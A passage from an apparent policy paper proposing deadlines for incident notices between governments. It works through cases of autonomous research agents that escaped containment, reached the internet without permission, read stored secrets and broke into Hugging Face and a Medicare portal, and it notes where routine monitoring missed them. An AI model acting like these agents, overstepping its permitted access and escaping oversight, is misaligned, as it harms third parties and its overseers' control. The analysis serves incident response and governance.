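The table applies the schedule to the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare break-in and the faults in Claude, assuming that the developer was in one country and the people affected were in the other. The last two columns assume that the developer is subject to California's or China's law and that the developer's government passes the report on within 24 hours of receiving it. Where the law would probably not require a report, the table gives the date that would apply if it did. All dates are the latest permitted, counting the first day of each incident as day 0.

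| Case | What happened | Illustrative schedule | California's rule | China's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, from 11 July 2026 | OpenAI tells the victim on day 9 | Day 8 (19 July, 18:03 UTC) | Probably no duty; otherwise day 25 (5 August) | Day 9 (20 July, 17:03 UTC) |
| Medicare portal, from 19 June 2026 | OpenAI emails the agency on day 83 | Day 55 (13 August) | Probably no duty; otherwise day 70 (28 August) | Probably no duty; otherwise day 55 or 56 |
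| Faults in Claude, from 5 August 2025 | Anthropic publishes a notice on day 35 | About day 20 (25 August) | No duty; otherwise day 36 to 49 | No duty; otherwise day 21 to 34 |

The schedule would have helped Hugging Face very little. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July. The alert concerned internal systems, but agents that could take control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets might have reached outside services too. A "possible" notice would therefore have been due six hours after the alert, though it could not have named the victim. An early update would have been due on 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. China's rule gives a similar date if the agents' damage to the developer's own systems was severe enough to bring the developer under the Chinese measures.

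A question would probably have worked faster than a notice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had broken in. If its government had asked the other side that day, an answer would have been due on 17 July, three days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI had no alert yet, so it might honestly have found nothing. But if Hugging Face already had the OpenAI server name, including it in the question would have shown the company where to look.

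An OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet without permission. Under a strict reading, the machine-speed trigger covers that, so the notice would have been due about six weeks before the attack. Probably no one would have sent it, since OpenAI's on-call staff looked at related behaviour in June and let the test continue.

The schedule does best on the Medicare portal. A staffed desk in the Australian government would have received a notice 28 days before OpenAI actually sent its email, which went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. In the notice, OpenAI could have said that an agent had entered the portal, listed the files the agent had read and explained that it was still checking for personal data. Engineers could have started repairing the flaw in mid-August instead of mid-September. Neither California's law nor China's would clearly have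 required OpenAI to report anything, because nobody was hurt and its own networks were intact.

For the faults in Claude, suppose that a hospital in the other country used the model to summarise patient notes. The trend trigger worked out earlier needs about 17 days on average to confirm a rise in errors, and the three days for notice bring the estimate to day 20. This assumes that software can spot an error in one of every ten affected answers. If it can do so in only one of every forty, the alarm would probably not have come before the sharp worsening of 29 August. With a day to recheck and three for notice, the hospital's government would then have heard on 2 September, the day Anthropic began to fix the problem. A notice on day 20 might have led the hospital to check its summaries more carefully for a few weeks. The notice would need to list the affected services, because customers who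 used Claude through Google were almost untouched.

### Where the schedule fails

A deadline can't start until somebody notices a problem. In the Hugging Face case, 199 of the 205 hours before the notice was due had passed when the alert came. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 55 days had passed by then. Cutting the six-hour limit to one hour would bring the Hugging Face deadline forward by only five of the 205 hours.

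An accord could shorten this part of the delay by requiring searches as well as notices. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through such a search. The two governments could agree that after any notice about an escaped agent, both must have their developers search recent logs for similar behaviour within, say, 14 days. They could also require a monthly review regardless of notices. If a monthly review caught every break-in, the other government would hear after 31 days at worst and after about 16 on average. That assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI's routine monitoring missed the Medicare break-in, and a review with the same blind spot would miss it too.

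Models that anyone can download are a harder problem. Somani and colleagues point out that people can use and modify such models with little oversight, so there may be no developer with logs to search. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all of China's models are of this kind. The notification duties would therefore fall mostly on American firms, which Washington might resent. Beijing could meet every deadline and still send almost no notices, which American officials might take for concealment. In these cases the accord would depend on questions from the victim's government, and often nobody would know who was running the agent.

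Agents also pass through third countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting of serious AI incidents, and 78 cases where it confirmed that no such rule existed. Only two of Australia's 45 provisions on general-purpose AI concerned incident reporting. If a Chinese agent attacked an American bank from a rented server in one of these countries, the government there would probably get no report from its own firms and so have nothing to pass on.

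Governments may be too slow to meet their part of the deadline. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices, from the Treasury to the NSA, that have some role in governing frontier AI. None is clearly in charge of reducing risks with other countries, and China has a similar problem. A two-hour limit won't work if nine offices first have to agree on which of them should write. Each side would need to give one office the authority to send a "possible" notice without asking the others.

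### Objections to fixed deadlines and frequent updates

The six-hour limit will produce false alarms. In the earlier invented example of a firm with 50 serious-looking alerts a month, about 35 false ones would still be open after six hours. If one in twenty of those involved possible contact with the other country, the firm would cause 1.7 false notices a month, and five such firms would cause nearly nine. A staffed desk can cope with that, about two a week, especially if most are withdrawn within three days. Fifteen such firms would cause 26 a month, and the desk's staff might well stop paying attention. The governments would then have to raise the trigger, for instance by requiring evidence of contact, not just the possibility of it.

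Frequent updates mean more messages. If no agent had stayed active after OpenAI began stopping its tests, the Hugging Face case would have produced about a dozen by the final deadline of 2 September: a first notice, two 12-hour reports, six weekly ones, a couple of early updates and the final report. OpenAI published five statements in roughly the same period. The Medicare case would have produced six messages instead of one email. This is a modest load for a government, since a weekly report can be just the words "no change". It would be heavier for a small developer handling several incidents at once, so a government might write the routine updates on the firm's behalf.

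Officials on both sides will worry about revealing secrets. Singer would keep two things out of any exchange with China on testing: how each side tries to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, and specialised knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could increase risks. A first notice needs neither. The victim's own logs already hold many of the times and addresses in it, so the notice reveals less than it seems to. The final report is harder to share safely because it explains how the agent escaped. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood offers a partial solution. The outside investigators saw the full records and disclosed whether anything important had been removed from the version they published. A rival government might not trust the other country's investigators, but it would at least know that something was missing.

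Singer also wants the American government to work closely with developers so that talks with China don't accidentally reveal intellectual property. If that consultation happened during an incident, it would use up the six hours. The firms should agree to the form in advance, and lawyers should review only information the form doesn't cover.

A firm may also fear that a notice will be treated as a confession. The European Commission has stated that reporting an incident under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable. American state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Center for American Progress, and an accord with China could hardly stop such investigations. The accord could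 set a narrower rule, under which nobody may use the notice itself as evidence but prosecutors remain free to use logs and witnesses. Aviation has a comparable practice of investigating near-misses without assigning blame. The rule would reduce the legal risk of reporting but not remove it, because prosecutors could still learn from the notice where to look.

Officials can treat a fixed deadline as permission to wait, but leaving out the number may not prevent that. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider "immediately" about a serious incident, and the Commission's draft guidance interprets that as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Since a rule without a number can later be given one, the sensible response is to choose a low number from the start. An official who waits until the last minute to report a machine-speed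 incident delays the notice by six hours at most. The final report would also give the time of each step, so a government that always sent its notices in the last ten minutes would find it hard to claim that it had acted immediately.

Governments might reject any binding schedule, as MacCarthy and Schonander would advise. They could still adopt the same numbers as targets, much as health ministries use 7-1-7, and exchange results once a year. Each side would report how many notices it sent, how many met the six-hour limit and which step took longest in those that missed it. A target would help officials end an argument less than a legal deadline would. But governments would learn within a year or two whether six hours is realistic, and could then decide whether to make it binding.
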